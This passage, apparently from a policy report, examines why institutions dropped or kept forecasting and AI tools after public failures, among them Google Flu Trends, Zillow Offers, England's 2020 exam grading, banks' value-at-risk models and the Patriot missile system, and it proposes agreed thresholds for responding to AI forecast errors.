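The neighbour's endorsement alone is less useful, because the institutions that keep a tool tend to be those that were lucky with it early on. In the example, the 74 ministries that kept the tool had an average miss rate of only 11% in their first five forecasts, though the true rate is 20%. They would overrate the tool at first, so a former user should ask for results from after the decision to keep it.

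Rivals also have reasons to hide their results. A foreign army, for example, will not publish its forecasts' Brier scores. Fear of falling behind may still persuade a general to bring a tool back, but the general could then rely on it more without trusting it more. The officers in Lushenko's survey did not trust an AI technology more when China or Russia had it too.

Staff may also keep using AI informally after their institution has withdrawn it, which can considerably reduce the hot stove effect. In Denrell's example, a disappointed user tried the option once more, and the average verdict was −0.14. The same formula gives −0.24 if she stops completely and −0.03 if she tries it five more times. A few staff who keep experimenting could therefore prevent most of the bias, if someone records what they find.

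Unofficial use of an AI tool is unlikely to correct distrust of it. An analyst who has quietly consulted a chatbot will probably present a good forecast as her own, and will have to take the blame for a bad one. The minister then sees neither the tool's successes nor its failures, while other staff may hear mostly about its successes. Allowing a small, declared trial after a tool is withdrawn would let the organisation learn from the same use how well it performs.

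New versions give leaders a reason to look again without admitting that they were wrong to withdraw. But because each version starts with a short record, new versions can also expose a good system to repeated early rejection. Suppose a vendor releases three versions, each right 80% of the time, and a ministry judges each one afresh after five forecasts. The chance that it rejects all three is only about 2%, so a ministry that dropped the first version but tries the later ones will probably keep one. But the chance that it rejects at least one is 60%, so frequent releases hurt the vendor if a single rejection is enough to make the ministry abandon it for good. Judging each version after 20 forecasts instead would cut the chance of at least one rejection to about 9%.

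## Which quantitative tools were dropped after a public failure?

An institution can drop a specific forecasting system or the method behind it, such as estimating illness from internet searches. In the five best-known cases, the owners withdrew the system, sometimes within days. Most of the methods stayed in use or returned later in another form.

Only three of these tools had produced bad or disputed results. The Policy Analysis Market never made a forecast, and the planning-programming-budgeting system lost support gradually, without a single public error.

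### Google Flu Trends

Many people with flu search for their symptoms online. Google's *How we help track flu trends* (2008) introduced a free website that used those searches to estimate how common flu was. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counts visits to doctors for flu-like illness, but its figures usually appear about two weeks late. An accurate estimate from searches could have warned doctors and health officials earlier.

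Google's engineers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 data points on flu and kept the terms that matched best. With so many candidates, some will match by luck. Searches about high-school basketball matched well because the basketball season, like the flu season, falls in winter, and the engineers had to remove them by hand. The finished model still partly tracked winter, and it missed the H1N1 flu pandemic that began in the spring of 2009.

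The engineers updated the model that year. But from August 2011, its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. Few people noticed until February 2013, when *Nature* reported that the estimates were more than double the CDC's.

Google's changes to its own search engine are a likelier cause of the errors than the usual explanation, that alarming news coverage had made healthy people search for flu. By early 2012 Google was suggesting possible diagnoses to people who searched for "fever" or "cough", which probably led more of them to search for flu. eWeek's *Google Refining Flu Spread Methodology as Flu Season Approaches* quotes a Google employee, Stefansen, who said that Americans made more flu-related searches in early 2013 than ever before, but one winter's news can't explain two years of errors in the same direction.

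Google spent two years repairing Flu Trends, first recalibrating the model using the peak of the 2012–13 season. The New York Times' *The New Thing in Google Flu Trends Is Traditional Data* (2014) describes a second overhaul, which added the CDC's figures. In August 2015, two and a half years after the *Nature* report, Google closed the site. Google's announcement, *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015), doesn't mention the errors, so they may have been only one of the reasons.

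Google had good grounds to close Flu Trends as a stand-alone monitor, because a simple projection from old CDC figures was more accurate. Between 2011 and 2013, the average error was 0.486 percentage points for Flu Trends, 0.311 for the projection and 0.232 for a model that combined the two. Search data were therefore worth keeping as one input among several, and that is roughly what happened when Google gave its data to the CDC and to researchers at Columbia University and Boston Children's Hospital. One of the Columbia researchers, Jeffrey Shaman, had led the team that won the CDC's contest to predict the flu season, according to Science Friday's *Forecasting the Flu* (2015). Google later returned to the idea with a research paper that uses AI to estimate flu from searches, according to Tom's Hardware's *Much maligned Google Flu Trends service gets an AI reboot*.

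### Zillow's house-buying business

In 2018 Zillow, an American property website, started a service called Zillow Offers that bought houses, did some repairs and resold them. The business depended on forecasting what a house would sell for three to six months later. Managers told investors that results would stay within two percentage points of breaking even.

In the second quarter of 2021, Zillow made 5.76%, well above that range, because prices rose faster than it had forecast. It then bought houses faster. Michigan Public (2021) reports that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter and sold only 3,032. By then, price growth had slowed, and Zillow expected to lose 5–7% on the homes it would sell in the fourth quarter.

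Zillow's profit in the spring was almost three times as large as the range allowed, which was already evidence that the forecasts were unreliable. But on Zillow's earnings call (2021), an analyst recalled that the chief executive, Rich Barton, had sounded more committed to the business with every quarter. People seldom treat a forecasting error as a failure when it makes money, so they can easily learn nothing from it.

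Zillow disclosed the failure itself, since listed companies have to report their losses. In October it announced a backlog in processing homes and stopped signing new contracts to buy them. About two weeks later it closed its home-buying business. In its results statement (2021), Zillow reported a write-down of about $304 million, predicted another $240–265 million of losses, and said it would cut about a quarter of its staff.

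Barton said Zillow could have blamed extraordinary events, adjusted its models and carried on. He thought it could solve its forecasting problems in most markets. But he told investors that the business would have to be much larger to offer sellers a competitive price, and he mentioned 10 or 20 times its current size. At ten times the size, a proportional write-down would have been about $3 billion, and the whole company had $3.2 billion in cash and investments. So Zillow could reasonably close the business without believing that human valuers would have forecast prices better.

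Zillow kept the Zestimate, its free estimate of a home's value. *Zillow sees revenue tick up as tension mounts over iBuyer fallout* (Dalrymple, 2021) reports that Barton promised to keep investing in it. The Zestimate is not especially accurate. In *How Accurate Is a Zestimate*, the estate agent Firks quotes Zillow's figures from August 2026, which put the median error at 1.78% for homes on the market and 7.20% for others. But Zillow loses no money when a Zestimate is wrong, because it doesn't own the house. Errors on single houses also partly cancel out over thousands of purchases, whereas a wrong forecast for the whole market affects every house at once.

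People who would have sold to Zillow could use an estate agent or another company that bought houses in the same way. In 2022 Zillow agreed to refer sellers to one such company, Opendoor, which would buy the houses with its own money.

### England's exam grades in 2020

The British government cancelled school exams in March 2020 because of the pandemic and told Ofqual, England's exam regulator, to find another way of awarding grades. For A levels, the exams that decide most university places, Ofqual asked teachers for the grade each student would probably have achieved and a ranking of the students in each subject.

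According to Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020), Ofqual's model predicted how many students in each school would get each grade in each subject, based on the school's past results and adjusted for how well the 2020 students had done in earlier exams. The teachers' ranking of students then determined who got which grade. For example, if a school has 20 history students and the model predicts two A* grades, the highest, the top two students in the ranking get them. If the teacher had recommended five A* grades, the next three students get a lower grade, however good they are.

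Ofqual wanted a model because teachers tend to be optimistic about their students' grades. In 2019, 51.1% of A-level grades were B or above, but the teachers' grades for 2020 would have raised that to about 65%. When Ofqual tested its model on 2019 results, predictions were within one grade for more than 90% of students in 51 of 55 subjects. That is a loose standard, since a student can lose a university place over one grade.

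Students got their results on 13 August. Out of 718,276 A-level grades, 39.1% (about 281,000) were lower than the teacher's grade and 2.2% were higher. Schools could see the failure themselves by comparing the two grades for every student.

Many people also thought the model favoured richer students. It relied more on teachers' grades in small classes, where past results are a poor guide. The share of grades at A or above rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools and by 0.3 percentage points at sixth-form and further education colleges, probably in part because private schools have more small classes. Schools Week reported that the model cut the share of the poorest pupils getting a C or above by 10.42 percentage points, compared with 8.34 for the best-off pupils.

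A later review, the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, says the regulators' own analyses found no widening of the gaps between groups. Both findings could be true if teachers had overestimated poorer pupils' grades more than other pupils'. According to the review, the perception of unfairness was a key cause of the public's anger, and few people had checked individual results before their release.

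The education secretary, Gavin Williamson, had said that using teachers' assessments "degrades every single exam result" (Lough, 2020, *U-turn will mean A-level and GCSE teacher grades stand*). On 15 August, Ofqual published rules for appeals based on mock exams and withdrew them the same day. Two days later, England dropped its grading model, as Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had already done. In *Statement from Roger Taylor, Chair, Ofqual* (2020), Taylor apologised and announced that students would get the higher of the teacher's grade and the model's.

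Since no exams took place, nobody can say how many individual grades either method got wrong. But if the students of 2020 were about as good as those of 2019, at least one entry in seven received a B or better that an exam would not have given. The switch to teachers' grades may therefore have made grades less accurate. Students who gained had no reason to protest, and the people who lost, such as applicants from other years competing for the same jobs, were hard to identify.

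The following January, with exams cancelled again, Williamson told Parliament: "This year, we will put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms." Over 44% of A-level grades that summer were A or A*, compared with about 25% in 2019.

### The Policy Analysis Market

The Policy Analysis Market was a project of DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense. Traders would have bought and sold contracts that paid out if a particular event happened in the Middle East. If a contract that pays $1 trades at 30 cents, the price implies a 30% chance of the event. DARPA hoped officials could use these prices to forecast political, economic and military developments in eight countries.

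On 28 July 2003, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan held a press conference to denounce the Pentagon's planned prediction market. The project's website had shown sample contracts on the assassination of the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat and the overthrow of Jordan's king. The senators objected that people would be able to profit from terrorism. The Pentagon cancelled the market the next day, a few days before traders could register.

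The market had no users and had made no errors. Critics objected to its morality and incentives, including the possibility that terrorists might bet on their own attacks, and even a record of accurate forecasts would not have answered them. John Poindexter, who headed the office behind the project, had already drawn fierce criticism for Total Information Awareness, a plan to search personal data for signs of terrorism, and some of that hostility probably spread to the market. He left the Pentagon within weeks.

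The US government returned to forecasting competitions seven years later, in 2010, when the intelligence agencies opened an internal prediction market. Staff with security clearances traded on it with play money. In 2011 IARPA, the agencies' research arm, started a forecasting tournament. Tetlock's team, which included many of the original superforecasters, won it. Robin Hanson, an economist who had helped to design the Policy Analysis Market, worked on a rival team's market. Forecasters in the tournament also predicted whether leaders would lose power and whether fighting would break out, but they competed for good scores, so nobody could make a large profit by predicting a killing.

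### Planning, programming and budgeting

The planning-programming-budgeting system (PPBS) was a procedure for deciding how to spend public money. Officials grouped spending by purpose, projected each programme's costs and effects several years ahead, and compared alternatives. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, introduced it at the Pentagon in the early 1960s. In August 1965 President Lyndon Johnson extended it to the rest of the federal government. His budget office ordered 22 agencies to adopt it and encouraged 17 others to.

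Most civilian agencies had few trained analysts and little data on what their programmes achieved. They submitted a lot of paperwork, but budget decisions changed little. Academics publicly criticised PPBS, but they could not point to one disastrous forecast, and there was no measure like a Brier score to show whether the system was working. In June 1971, less than six years after Johnson's announcement, President Nixon's budget office stopped requiring the paperwork, and agencies went back to ordinary budgeting.

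The Pentagon kept PPBS, although the Vietnam War had badly damaged the reputation of McNamara and his analysts. Acquisition Talk's *How McNamara's top-down structure was flipped, but equally insidious forces prevailed* (2020) reports that the defence secretary's analysts drafted the programmes under McNamara. Afterwards the army, navy and air force drafted their own, using the same categories and projecting their spending into the future, and the analysts reviewed the drafts. Dietvorst's experiments found that people accept a model's forecasts more readily when they can adjust them a little, and the armed services may have accepted PPBS for a similar reason.

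The wider idea of tying budgets to measured results has returned repeatedly. GAO's *Performance Budgeting* (1997), a report by the US Congress's auditors, lists several government-wide attempts since 1950. According to a report from the IBM Center for The Business of Government, PPBS helped lay the groundwork for reforms in the 1990s, above all a 1993 law that made agencies set goals and report results.

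### What became of the methods

| Tool | Time from public failure to withdrawal | What took over | What became of the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Flu Trends | 30 months | The CDC's own reports | Researchers used search data alongside other data |
| Zillow Offers | About two weeks | Estate agents and rival buyers | The Zestimate continued, and rivals kept buying homes |
| England's exam model | 4 days | Teachers' grades | Ruled out for 2021, then used again in its older form when exams returned |
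| Policy Analysis Market | 1 day after the press conference | Ordinary intelligence analysis | Prediction market in 2010, tournament in 2011 |
| PPBS in civilian agencies | No single failure; dropped within six years | Ordinary budgeting | The Pentagon kept it; results-based budgeting returned in 1993 |

Exam boards use an older form of the exam model in normal years. Ofqual's report explains that they use statistical predictions based on students' earlier results to help decide how many marks earn each grade. The Office for Statistics Regulation thinks many people didn't know this and so took the 2020 model for something entirely new. The routine version influences grades across the whole country, but each student's grade still depends on her own marks.

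Several of the methods returned in roles where a wrong forecast did less harm or the harm fell on someone else. Search data became one input to a flu model, forecasters competed for scores instead of cash, and Zillow's price estimates informed people who were buying and selling houses with their own money.

Counting only cancelled products will overstate how much trust a failure destroys, because a ministry that cancels a named AI forecaster may receive the same sort of forecast a year later through another supplier's software. But checking only whether the method exists ten years later misses what was lost in the meantime. After 2003 the US government went without a forecasting market for seven years, during which it could have been building a track record. The Office for Statistics Regulation feared a similar loss in Britain, because public bodies might avoid useful models to escape another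 public backlash.

### What made these tools easy to drop

The two fastest withdrawals involved people the public could picture: 18-year-olds losing university places in England, and named leaders whose deaths strangers might bet on in the Policy Analysis Market. Flu Trends harmed no identifiable person, and Google kept it going for two and a half years after its public failure. Deadlines may also explain the difference in speed, since English students had to settle their university places within days and a decision two months later would have been useless to most of them.

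All five tools also had an owner who could end them with an announcement. Google, Zillow and the Pentagon needed nobody else's agreement, and the budget office only had to change its instructions to agencies. Responsibility was less clear in England, where an MP said at a House of Commons hearing that events suggested there might be no single authority making the final decision, and asked who had been responsible for what. But the government and Ofqual could decide together, without a new law or a court ruling.

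In each case an older procedure was also ready to take over. The CDC was still counting doctors' visits and estate agents were still selling houses. The switch was unusually easy in England because the exam boards already held the teachers' grades, which the model needed as an input. If Ofqual had asked teachers only for rankings, the government would have had nothing to switch to in August. A department can drop an AI system more safely if it keeps the old procedure running, but this also makes it easier to drop a good system in a panic.

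In three of the cases, critics could also compare the tool's output with the CDC's counts, the prices houses actually sold for, or teachers' grades. Teachers' grades were a poor benchmark, since teachers were known to be optimistic, but they were the only one students and parents had. An institution that publishes a forecast next to a human estimate invites this comparison, and should say beforehand how accurate the human estimates have been.

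### Why five famous cases prove little about how often this happens

People remember these cases because they were dramatic. Tools that survived a scandal, or that an office stopped using without telling anyone, make duller stories. Suppose 100 tools fail in public, and their owners drop 10 and keep 90. If textbooks and newspapers go on mentioning 8 of the dropped tools but only 9 of the kept ones, nearly half of the remembered cases will be tools that were dropped, although only one in ten of the tools that failed was dropped.

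The same problem affects the features the five cases share: a single owner, an old procedure to fall back on and identifiable victims. Many tools with these features may have survived their failures, in which case the features explain little. Finding out would require starting with a list of tools in use on a given date, such as every forecasting contract a government held in 2015, then recording which failed in public and what happened to each one afterwards.

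## Which tools stayed in use after a public failure, and why?

Opinion polls, weather forecasts, banks' risk models, central bank forecasts and the Patriot missile system have all failed badly in public, and institutions still rely on all five. In each case someone investigated the failure and changed something, though not always the thing that had gone wrong. Five well-known cases can't show how often tools stay in use after a public failure, but they do show why these five did.

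### Opinion polls after 1948

In the 1948 US presidential election, the three best-known pollsters all expected Thomas Dewey to beat President Harry Truman. *The 1948 Presidential Election Polls* reports that Archibald Crossley had Dewey 5 points ahead and Elmo Roper had him 15 ahead. George Gallup's final poll also put him 5 ahead. Truman won by about 5 points. Gallup told reporters that undecided voters had gone to Truman late, and he called polling "an infant science", Time reported that month.

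The Social Science Research Council, which promotes American social science, announced an inquiry about a week after the 1948 election, and newspapers were reporting its findings by the end of December. The full report, Mosteller's *The pre-election polls of 1948* (1949), runs to nearly 400 pages. Lusinchi explains in *Annals of Science* that the Council hurried partly because social scientists were losing a fight in Congress for a place in the planned National Science Foundation, and it wanted to stop opponents from using the polls against them.

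All three pollsters had used quota sampling, in which each interviewer had to find a set number of men, women, young people and so on, but could choose which ones. Probability sampling selects people at random, and everyone has a known chance of selection. The statistician W. Edwards Deming had argued in 1947 that past success with a method like quota sampling gives no objective basis for predicting how far off the next survey will be. A poll's margin of error is in effect such a prediction, and quota pollsters had no sound way to make one.

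Lusinchi finds that the Council's committee kept the dispute over sampling from becoming central to its inquiry because it didn't want to publicise a quarrel within social science. Government statisticians and researchers at the University of Michigan already used probability sampling. Roper tried it in some of his 1949 surveys, without success, and commercial pollsters moved towards it slowly.

Pollsters, meanwhile, wanted to reform their profession themselves. In June 1949, Elmo Wilson, president of the pollsters' association, told its conference that opinion research had suffered "a set-back, but by no means an eclipse". He wanted a review board on standards and insisted that the standards "must be self-imposed", according to the *Proceedings of the American Association for Public Opinion Research* (Bower, 1949).

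In 1952, pollsters overcorrected for their failure in 1948, although some caution was reasonable with so few elections to learn from. Gallup's final poll gave Dwight Eisenhower 47% and Adlai Stevenson 40%, with 13% undecided. Time reported that most experienced pollsters stressed the undecided voters and explained why nobody should trust Eisenhower's lead. Samuel Stouffer, who had sat on the 1948 committee, thought Stevenson could win enough of them to carry the election (Lukas, 1952, *Stouffer Says Odds Even on Adlai*). Dividing the undecided voters in proportion to each candidate's support gives Eisenhower 54%, and he won 55%.

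Polling deserved to survive its failure in 1948, because Gallup's error that year was much smaller than his seven-point error in 1936, when people praised his accuracy because he had picked the winner. The *Literary Digest*, a magazine whose 1936 poll missed by nearly 20 points, never ran another, and its readers could turn to Gallup, Roper and Crossley. In 1948 all three were wrong, as were the journalists who had been sure Dewey would win, so nobody had a better forecaster to turn to.

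### Weather forecasts after the storm of October 1987

The storm that hit southern England on the night of 15 October 1987 was Britain's worst since 1703. It killed 18 people, brought down 15 million trees and cost insurers £2 billion, according to *The October Storm* (Golding, 2018). Golding, a scientist at Britain's Met Office, credits forecasters with issuing a severe weather forecast on 11 October and warning their specialist customers on time on the 15th.

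Television and radio forecasts to the public that evening mentioned strong winds but presented heavy rain as the main threat. The Met Office's *The Great Storm of 1987* acknowledges that national broadcasts had not mentioned exceptionally strong winds by the time most people went to bed. The Met Office warned the Ministry of Defence at 1.35 a.m.

The government published the findings of two outside experts, Sir Peter Swinnerton-Dyer and Professor Robert Pearce, in a written answer to Parliament (Hansard, 1988). They found that uncertainty about the atmosphere over the Bay of Biscay made the computer forecasts disagree, which led to the lack of adequate public warning. The *Sunday Times*, however, said the report accused staff of incompetence and of relying too heavily on computers, according to NZPA-Reuter's *Weathermen reap whirlwind*. Staff had pointed to a shortage of weather ships, so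 within four months people had blamed the data, the models and the operators.

The Met Office repaired the step that had failed most clearly by setting up the National Severe Weather Warning Service, which gives government and the public coordinated warnings at three levels of seriousness. Later it also began to run each forecast many times, a method called ensemble forecasting. In 1987, disagreement between computer forecasts left forecasters without a clear message. With an ensemble, if 15 of 50 runs produce hurricane-force winds, a warning service can announce a 30% chance and let hospitals and railways decide how to respond.

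Forecasts also became much better. In its *30th Anniversary of the 1987 Storm*, the Met Office said its four-day forecast in 2017 was as accurate as its one-day forecast had been in 1987. The grid squares in its UK model had shrunk from 75 km across to 1.5 km. Faster computers would probably have brought most of this improvement even without the storm.

Weather forecasting deserved to stay in use after its public failures. Forecasters learn the next day whether they were right, so they can judge one terrible forecast against thousands of ordinary ones. The same daily check lets them compare a new AI model with the old method. Abandoning forecasts would have left people with less warning of the next storm.

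### Banks' risk models after 2008

Value at risk is a bank's estimate of how much it could lose on its trading. If a bank's one-day value at risk at the 99% level is £10 million, it should expect, according to its model, to lose more than that on only one day in 100. Regulators let banks use such models to calculate how much capital they must hold, meaning their own money that can absorb losses. Banks profit from holding less capital, so regulators needed a way to catch models that understated the risk.

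The Basel Committee, an international group of bank supervisors, published its method for checking banks' risk models in January 1996, in the *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"*. The bank counts the days, over the previous 250 business days, on which it lost more than that day's value at risk, the loss its model predicts will be exceeded on 1% of days. These days are called exceptions, and an accurate model should produce about 2.5 of them. Supervisors multiply the model's risk figure by a set number to get the minimum capital the bank must hold, and that number rises from the fifth exception onwards.

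The multipliers below come from the Basel Committee's current table. The last three columns give the chance that a model falls in each zone, assuming exceptions on different days are independent.

| Zone | Exceptions in 250 days | Multiplier | Accurate model (losses exceed the estimate on 1% of days) | Poor model (2% of days) | Bad model (3% of days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 1.50 | 89% | 44% | 13% |
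| Amber | 5–9 | 1.70 to 1.92 | 11% | 53% | 65% |
| Red | 10 or more | 2.00 | 0.03% | 3% | 22% |

The table shows why the Committee rejected a single threshold. A cutoff of five exceptions would have failed one accurate model in nine, and a cutoff of ten would have passed about 97% of poor models. With three zones, supervisors treat the middle (amber) zone as ambiguous. SAMA's *Statistical considerations in defining the backtesting zones*, the Saudi central bank's version of the text, describes amber results as consistent with either an accurate or an inaccurate model.

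This rule sets in advance how much each error should change a bank's reliance on its model. After a fifth exception, the bank can keep the model without defending it publicly, but must hold about 13% more capital against trading losses. After a tenth, the increase is a third. The rule also prevents people from making the decision while they are alarmed by recent losses.

In 2007 and 2008, many large banks had losses above their value at risk far more often than their models implied. The count of these losses looks back over a year, so models that had looked accurate in a calm market kept their green rating as the market worsened, and the penalty came after the losses. The count also ignores size, so a loss £1 above the estimate counts the same as one £1 billion above it.

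The Committee responded in 2009 by requiring banks to calculate a second value-at-risk figure from a period of market stress. In 2016 it published rules that based capital requirements on expected shortfall, the average loss on the worst 2.5% of days, instead of value at risk.

Suppose two trading desks each have 25 bad days in 1,000. Both lose £10 million a day on 15 of them. On the other 10, one desk loses £11 million a day and the other £100 million. Both have a 99% value at risk of £10 million, but their expected shortfall, the average loss over the 25 bad days, is £10.4 million for the first and £46 million for the second. When losses follow a normal curve, the two measures are almost equal, at 2.33 and 2.34 standard deviations. Expected shortfall therefore adds the most information when rare losses are unusually large.

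Value at risk stayed in use because supervisors still score banks' models with it. Anyone can see whether a day's loss exceeded a threshold, but one day's loss is little evidence of whether a predicted average was right. The Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach* also covers tests against a threshold for individual trading desks. Value at risk was worth keeping as a threshold that people can check, but not as the only guide to how much a bank could lose.

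### Bank of England forecasts after the inflation of 2021 to 2023

British inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022, against a target of 2%. The Bank of England had seriously underestimated what the energy crisis after Russia's invasion of Ukraine would do to prices, and had at first assumed that the rise was temporary, according to the Economics Observatory's *Why did the Bank of England need a review of its forecasting record?*

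In July 2023 the Bank of England's governing body announced that Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, would review the Bank's forecasting. In his review, which the Bank published on 12 April 2024, Bernanke found "significant shortcomings" in its main model. He made 12 recommendations on the Bank's models and data, how it uses forecasts to set interest rates, and how it explains itself to the public. The published forecast also blended the staff's projections with the views of the committee that sets interest rates, so, according to Central Banking's *What is forecasting for?*, it might be a forecast that nobody believed.

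Blending also makes it hard to learn from errors. Suppose the staff's model forecasts inflation of 4%, the committee lowers this to 3%, and inflation is 6%. The public sees an error of three points and blames the model, which was off by only two. The same will happen in a ministry that publishes a single number after officials adjust an AI forecast, unless it keeps both versions.

The Bank promised what City AM called "once in a generation" reform. In May 2025 it published two alternative scenarios for the economy beside its central forecast, and since November 2025 the minutes of its rate-setting meetings have included each member's own reasons. Outsiders can easily see these changes in presentation, but it's much harder for them to judge how the Bank is rebuilding its models.

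Economists disagreed about the review. In *The Bernanke Review*, King's College London's collection of responses, Robert Wood of Pantheon Macroeconomics called the review "a huge missed opportunity". Tomasz Wieladek of the investment firm T. Rowe Price warned that tying interest-rate guidance to scenarios might make investors demand a higher return for holding British assets.

Even so, the case for keeping the forecasts was stronger than the headlines implied. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) formally evaluated the Bank's inflation forecasts and found that, despite large recent errors, they were still accurate relative to common benchmarks. The Bank also needs some view of the future to set interest rates, because changes in rates take many months to affect prices. It had good reason to repair its models, but replacing them with a simple benchmark would probably have made its forecasts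 worse.

### The Patriot system after 2003

Patriot is a US Army air-defence system. Its radar detects objects in the sky, its computer classifies them, and its launchers fire missiles at those classified as hostile. It needs an operator's permission to fire in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. The computer identifies what is there now rather than forecasting, but operators must similarly decide when to believe it.

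Hawley (2017) writes in *Patriot Wars* that Patriot's performance against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991 made the Army too confident in the system's automatic mode. Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, warned of the dangers in an unpublished paper in 1992. The Army nevertheless cut crews' training and experience. According to a 2003 service briefing reported by Government Executive, officers had trained mainly to deal with ballistic missiles for 12 years, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had weakened.

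During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, a Patriot unit shot down a British Tornado that the system had classified as a missile aimed at its radar. The crew had less than ten seconds to decide whether to fire. Commanders then had units keep their launchers on standby so that the system could not fire until someone had checked the target again.

The new check didn't prevent the next error. Radar interference produced a false track that the system identified as a ballistic missile. An officer at battalion headquarters ordered units to bring their launchers to ready, intending only that they prepare. The officer either didn't know or didn't remember what "ready" would do. Because the units were in automatic mode, a launcher fired at once, and the interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18. Three aircrew died in the two incidents.

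The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, then stopped Patriot units from firing without permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles arrive too fast for units to wait for permission, and Hawley says the decision effectively took Patriot out of the fight. Patriot faced no more Iraqi ballistic missiles, so nobody learned how much the restriction would have weakened the defence against them. The restriction was still in place in 2017.

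The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the US defence secretary, judged the system as a whole more favourably. Its summary report (2005) calls Patriot's missile defence "a substantial success". Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it protected, eight certainly with success and one probably. The Board attributed the friendly-fire incidents partly to the electronic system that aircraft use to identify themselves as friendly, which had performed very badly, as it had in earlier exercises. Patriot units also received too little information from other air-defence systems. The Board criticised the largely automatic operating procedure, in which operators had learned to trust the software, and recommended giving them more oversight and control.

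The friendly-fire rate of American Patriot units looks very different when measured per engagement than per flight. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that two of their 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft, an 18% rate that the Army itself called unacceptable. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so roughly one in 20,000 ended in a mistaken shot. There were more than 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile, so even very rare misclassifications will make up a large share of the system's alarms. The 18% figure matters most to a crew deciding whether to believe an alarm.

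By late 2004 the U.S. Army was describing changes to Patriot's hardware, software and tactics, but the actual fixes were uneven. The Army designed new software and a larger command post to give crews a fuller picture. When it tested them in 2006, mistakes like those of 2003 were, in Hawley's words, "still all-too-frequent", and the request to release the software mostly left them out. The Pentagon's testing office, DOT&E, had meanwhile called for tests with realistic numbers of targets, including friendly aircraft. By 2017 crews were learning to question the system's classifications, but their training was not much longer than before, and similar mistakes still occurred in tests.

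The United States now relies on Patriot more than ever. Coalition forces fired at least 1,700 of its missiles in five weeks of the 2026 war with Iran, after which the Pentagon announced a $4.76 billion contract to speed up production (Foreign Policy Research Institute, 2026, *Scaling Patriot Production*). In August it announced agreements to triple production (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon moves to triple Patriot, quadruple THAAD interceptor production*), and in October the Army's head of missile buying called more Patriots a top priority (Myers, 2026, *Army re-evaluating munitions procurement goals as Iran war continues*). These orders show how badly the military needs interceptors, but they are little evidence of how far crews trust the computer's classifications.

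Patriot deserved to stay in use as a missile defence. Its automatic mode is harder to judge, because people can't approve each shot during a mass missile attack, and Hawley accepts that some situations require it. Using that mode was a poor choice in 2003, when few enemy missiles were flying among thousands of friendly aircraft and the crews had little training in when to doubt the system.

### Testing the explanations

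| Tool | Best available substitute | How often events test it | Who led the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Election polls | Journalists' judgment, which was also wrong | Every election | Social scientists and pollsters |
| Weather forecasts | None | Every day | The Met Office, after an outside review |
| Value at risk | Regulators' standard formula | Every trading day | Bank supervisors |
| Bank of England forecasts | Simple benchmark forecasts, which were no better | Every few months | The Bank, after an outside review |
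| Patriot | None against ballistic missiles | In tests and wars | The Army, under Air Force restrictions |

Most of the tools that stayed in use did so because their owners had no good substitute. The owners of the five abandoned tools, such as England's exam-grading model and Google Flu Trends, all had an older procedure ready to take over. Value at risk is the exception among the surviving tools, since regulators already had a standard formula that they could have imposed on every bank. They kept the banks' models because these responded better to each bank's actual risks, but changed how they used the results.

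Routine scoring is a weaker explanation for why some tools were kept and others abandoned. Google could compare Flu Trends with official figures every week and still closed it. Scoring helps people decide whether to keep a tool, but only if somebody acts on the scores. Tests had revealed Patriot's classification errors before the war, but the operators' training never covered them.

A profession that is responsible for fixing its own tool can keep it in use after a failure, because its members go on using the tool and know where it fails. But the profession also has its own interests to protect. The Social Science Research Council played down the dispute about sampling that pollsters most needed to settle. The Met Office and the Bank of England brought in outsiders, which probably made their findings more credible.

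Legal and budgetary commitments matter less than one might expect. Parliament has made the Bank responsible for keeping prices stable, which practically obliges it to forecast, and the Army could not quickly replace dozens of Patriot units. But the American budgeting system PPBS was backed by a presidential order, and civilian agencies still dropped it within six years. A commitment gives an organisation time to repair a tool, but whether the tool then stays in use depends on the other factors. Ten cases are too few to rank the four explanations more firmly.

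### Agreeing the response before the failure

A ministry could apply the three zones to an AI forecaster. The next table shows one possible rule for every 100 events to which the system gives a 90% chance. The last three columns give the chance of each outcome if such events happen 90% of the time (a calibrated system), 85% of the time or 70% of the time.

| Misses in 100 | Agreed response | Calibrated | Slightly overconfident | Badly overconfident |
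|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–14 | Carry on | 93% | 46% | Under 0.1% |
| 15–19 | Investigate, and require a second source for important decisions | 7% | 44% | 1% |
| 20 or more | Stop acting on the forecasts, but keep scoring them | 0.2% | 11% | 99% |

Unlike a single cut-off, this rule lets a minister respond to a doubtful record without cancelling the contract. She can also cite it when critics demand that she act on one badly wrong forecast, which reduces the blame she faces for keeping the tool.

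The banks' experience suggests three additions to the rule. It needs a separate clause for disasters, perhaps one that immediately suspends the tool's use for one kind of decision. It must also count misses from the same event only once. If 12 questions all depend on whether one ceasefire holds, its collapse should count as one miss. After the vendor changes the underlying model, the ministry should require a second source until the new version has its own track record.

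Someone other than a tool's sponsor has to count its failures. Bank supervisors can impose their multiplier whether or not a bank agrees that its model is at fault. The Army both used Patriot's new software and judged whether it was ready, and when it asked to release the software, it passed over the test results that supported waiting.

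## What did the US military do after AI errors in 2026?

The US military kept its AI tools after two serious failures in 2026, and the number of people using the largest of them doubled between January and September. On 28 February, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit a primary school in Minab, Iran. That spring, American forces also prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report that an analyst produced with a chatbot.

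The military was wrong about what a building was and what a ship was carrying. Both were errors about existing facts that people could have checked beforehand, not forecasts. Most of the details come from anonymous officials, who disagree about how far AI was to blame for the strike.

### Maven before the war

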